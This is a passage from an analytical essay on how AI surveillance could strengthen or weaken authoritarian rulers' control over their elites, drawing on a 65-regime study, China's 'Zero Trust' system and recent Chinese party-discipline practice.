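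The small number of people at the top also weakens one of Anastasopoulos and Lian's objections to authoritarian AI, which is that searching for rare threats among millions of people produces a huge number of false alarms. They accept that AI works better on people the state has already identified, and the state knows who every member of the Central Committee is. If a system wrongly flags 1 percent of loyal people, checking 500 officials once produces only about five false alarms.

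But a ruler would want to keep checking, and weekly checks would produce about 260 false alarms a year if the errors were unrelated from week to week. He could set the system to raise fewer alarms, but it would then miss more real plots, a trade-off that Anastasopoulos and Lian call the "calibration dilemma." Acting on every alarm could be worse, because officials who fear for their posts may move against the ruler, as Khrushchev's colleagues did. A system that wrongly flagged only one loyal official in 10,000 at each check would give two or three false alarms a year, so accuracy matters a great deal even with so few people to watch.

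Monitoring can also work without being accurate if officials believe in it. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a "panopticon bluff," after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching. In 1953, Khrushchev and Malenkov avoided talking at Malenkov's home although nobody was listening there, but they found other places to talk. People may also lose their fear of a system once they see it make mistakes.

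### A study of 65 authoritarian regimes

The most direct statistical evidence comes from *When Algorithms Replace Parties* (Martínez Pérez, 2026), a conference paper on 65 authoritarian regimes between 2000 and 2023. Martínez Pérez argues that AI surveillance gives a ruler information about his elite that he once had to get through parties and other institutions. Officials who know he is watching will pretend to be loyal and talk less among themselves (what the paper calls "horizontal communication"). They can then no longer bargain with him as a group, so he needs to satisfy fewer of them.

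To test this, Martínez Pérez combined an index of AI surveillance, covering tools such as facial recognition and predictive policing, with V-Party, a database in which experts rate political parties. Because the method compares each regime with itself over time, a permanent difference between two countries, such as a long history of one-man rule in one of them, can't produce the results. The method also adjusts for changes that affected all regimes in the same year.

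Where regimes adopted more AI surveillance, power became more personalized, ruling coalitions shrank, ruling-party elites became more cohesive, and opposition parties won a smaller share of seats in the legislature. The monitoring argument predicts these results. But ruling parties' local structures also became stronger, which doesn't fit the expectation that AI will leave the party existing in name only. If cameras and software replaced the party as the ruler's source of information, he would have less reason to maintain branches in every district.

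Martínez Pérez predicted this, arguing that local networks turn into instruments of territorial control. This is plausible because when software flags a problem in a village, somebody still has to go there and deal with it. The combination fits a party that is becoming stronger as the ruler's instrument while its senior members become less able to limit him. China has followed a similar path under Xi, where the party has grown but no longer restrains its leader.

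By cohesion, Martínez Pérez means unity around the ruler, not colleagues' ability to stand together against him. Outside experts can rate only the unity they see, and frightened officials may look much like loyal ones, both to those experts and to the ruler. If the argument about pretended loyalty is right, part of the measured cohesion is probably fear.

The study is weak evidence for any strong conclusion. Only conference participants have had access to the full paper, and the public abstracts give no effect sizes, so the rise in personalization could be large or very small. The abstract for a September 2026 conference repeats most of the April findings but leaves out the one on local party structures. Martínez Pérez may have dropped that result to save space, or it may not have held up.

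It is also uncertain what causes what. A ruler gathering power for other reasons may purge his rivals and buy surveillance systems in the same few years, and comparing a regime with its own past doesn't rule this out. Most of the tools in the index are used to watch streets and social media, so a high score doesn't show that anyone is reading ministers' messages. The study covers surveillance, so it can't show what would happen if AI took over officials' work.

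### Data systems in China's party discipline

China's discipline inspectors already use software to watch officials, mostly by tracking money. The best-known early system was "Zero Trust," which the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed with the party's discipline bodies. Stephen Chen (2019) described it for the South China Morning Post in *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*. The system could search more than 150 government databases and map an official's relationships with family and friends. If one of them bought a car, bid for a government contract or suddenly had more savings, it estimated the chance of corruption and alerted the authorities if that chance was high enough.

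From 2012 the system helped catch 8,721 officials, most of whom kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. But it ran in only 30 counties and cities, generally in poor areas far from the centers of power. A researcher on the project told Stephen Chen that this was meant to avoid large-scale resistance from bureaucrats. Even so, at least three local governments in Hunan province switched it off. In Xiushui, a county in Jiangxi province, some officials objected that no law authorized a machine to search sensitive databases.

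Officials in these places seem to have blocked the system without organizing anything that looked like a plot. Each government could find its own reasons to stop cooperating. But they were resisting a pilot project that the national leadership had not imposed, so their success is weak evidence that Politburo members could refuse monitoring that Xi wanted.

The leadership has since given the technology much stronger support. *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive*, a 2025 commentary by Stefanie Kam for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes how inspectors in the city of Suihua used a DeepSeek model to search records of old-age subsidies. They found payments to three dead people, which led them to a wider fraud. In Zhejiang province, inspectors detained a manager of state assets after AI flagged suspicious bids for public projects, according to The Standard's *China enlists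 AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* (2026). One inspector said there were too many bids for people to check, so the software supplied leads and the staff followed them up.

Wang and Li (2026) argue in *Practical Challenges and Optimization Pathways of Digital Intelligence Empowerment in Discipline Inspection and Supervision* that the technology often gives inspectors little help and that organizational barriers hinder it.

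None of these cases involved officials conspiring against a leader, but the party treats banding together as an offense in itself. In a January 2026 report, Li Xi, the head of the party's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, listed officials who form cliques or engage in "non-organizational activities" among the commission's targets, according to the text Xinhua published. He also called for algorithms to help inspectors assess leads, question suspects and review cases. A notice about the local leadership changes that began in 2026 put forming cliques first in a list of ten bans, which also covered canvassing for votes.

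There is no public evidence that inspectors use AI to search for cliques, but the methods they use on corruption would transfer easily. *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026) reports that in a case against Li Yong, a former general manager of a state oil company, investigators compared decades of work records with business and personal connections to find the partners and subordinates involved. The same kind of search could show which generals had served together and which ministers owed their careers to the same patron, but not what they said to each other in person, away from their phones.

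### Who reads the warnings

A warning protects the ruler only if it reaches him and he believes it. A computer scientist who worked on Zero Trust said that an official's superior could respond to an alert by contacting the official and helping him avoid worse mistakes. But the superior, or anyone else who sees the alert before the ruler does, could also bury it or use it to demand a favor.

Chinese law divides some of this power. The National People's Congress's *Supervision Law of the People's Republic of China* (2018) lets the state commissions that work alongside the party's inspectors approve technical surveillance in major corruption cases, but requires another agency to carry it out. This makes it harder for one agency to spy on officials alone, but it also means that more people know which officials are under surveillance and could warn them.

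The law also limits the head of the national commission, the country's chief investigator, to two consecutive terms. The National People's Congress passed the law nine days after abolishing the same limit for the president, and the version amended in 2024 keeps the limit for the commission's head. This may simply follow the practice for other state posts.

The leadership clearly worries about its investigators. Li Xi reported that discipline bodies opened cases against 4,119 of their own staff in 2025 and detained 313. In its communique, translated in Tracking People's Daily's *What the CCDI Plenary Tells us about China's Anti-Corruption & Discipline Inspection* (2026), the commission calls for preventing "darkness under the lamp," an idiom for misconduct among inspectors. Li also wanted stricter approval for anyone collecting or searching the data. Such controls protect Xi against an ambitious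 inspector, but he still has to trust whoever grants the approvals.

A discipline chief who held records on every member of the Politburo would be in a position much like Beria's in 1953. Both his colleagues and the ruler would have good reason to fear him. If he joined a plot, he could delete the evidence and tell the plotters which commanders the ruler suspected. Xi could have the AI's warnings sent straight to his office, but he would then depend on the aides and engineers who ran the system there. AI monitoring could make a ruler safer from most of his colleagues but more vulnerable to the few people who can see or change its warnings before they reach him.
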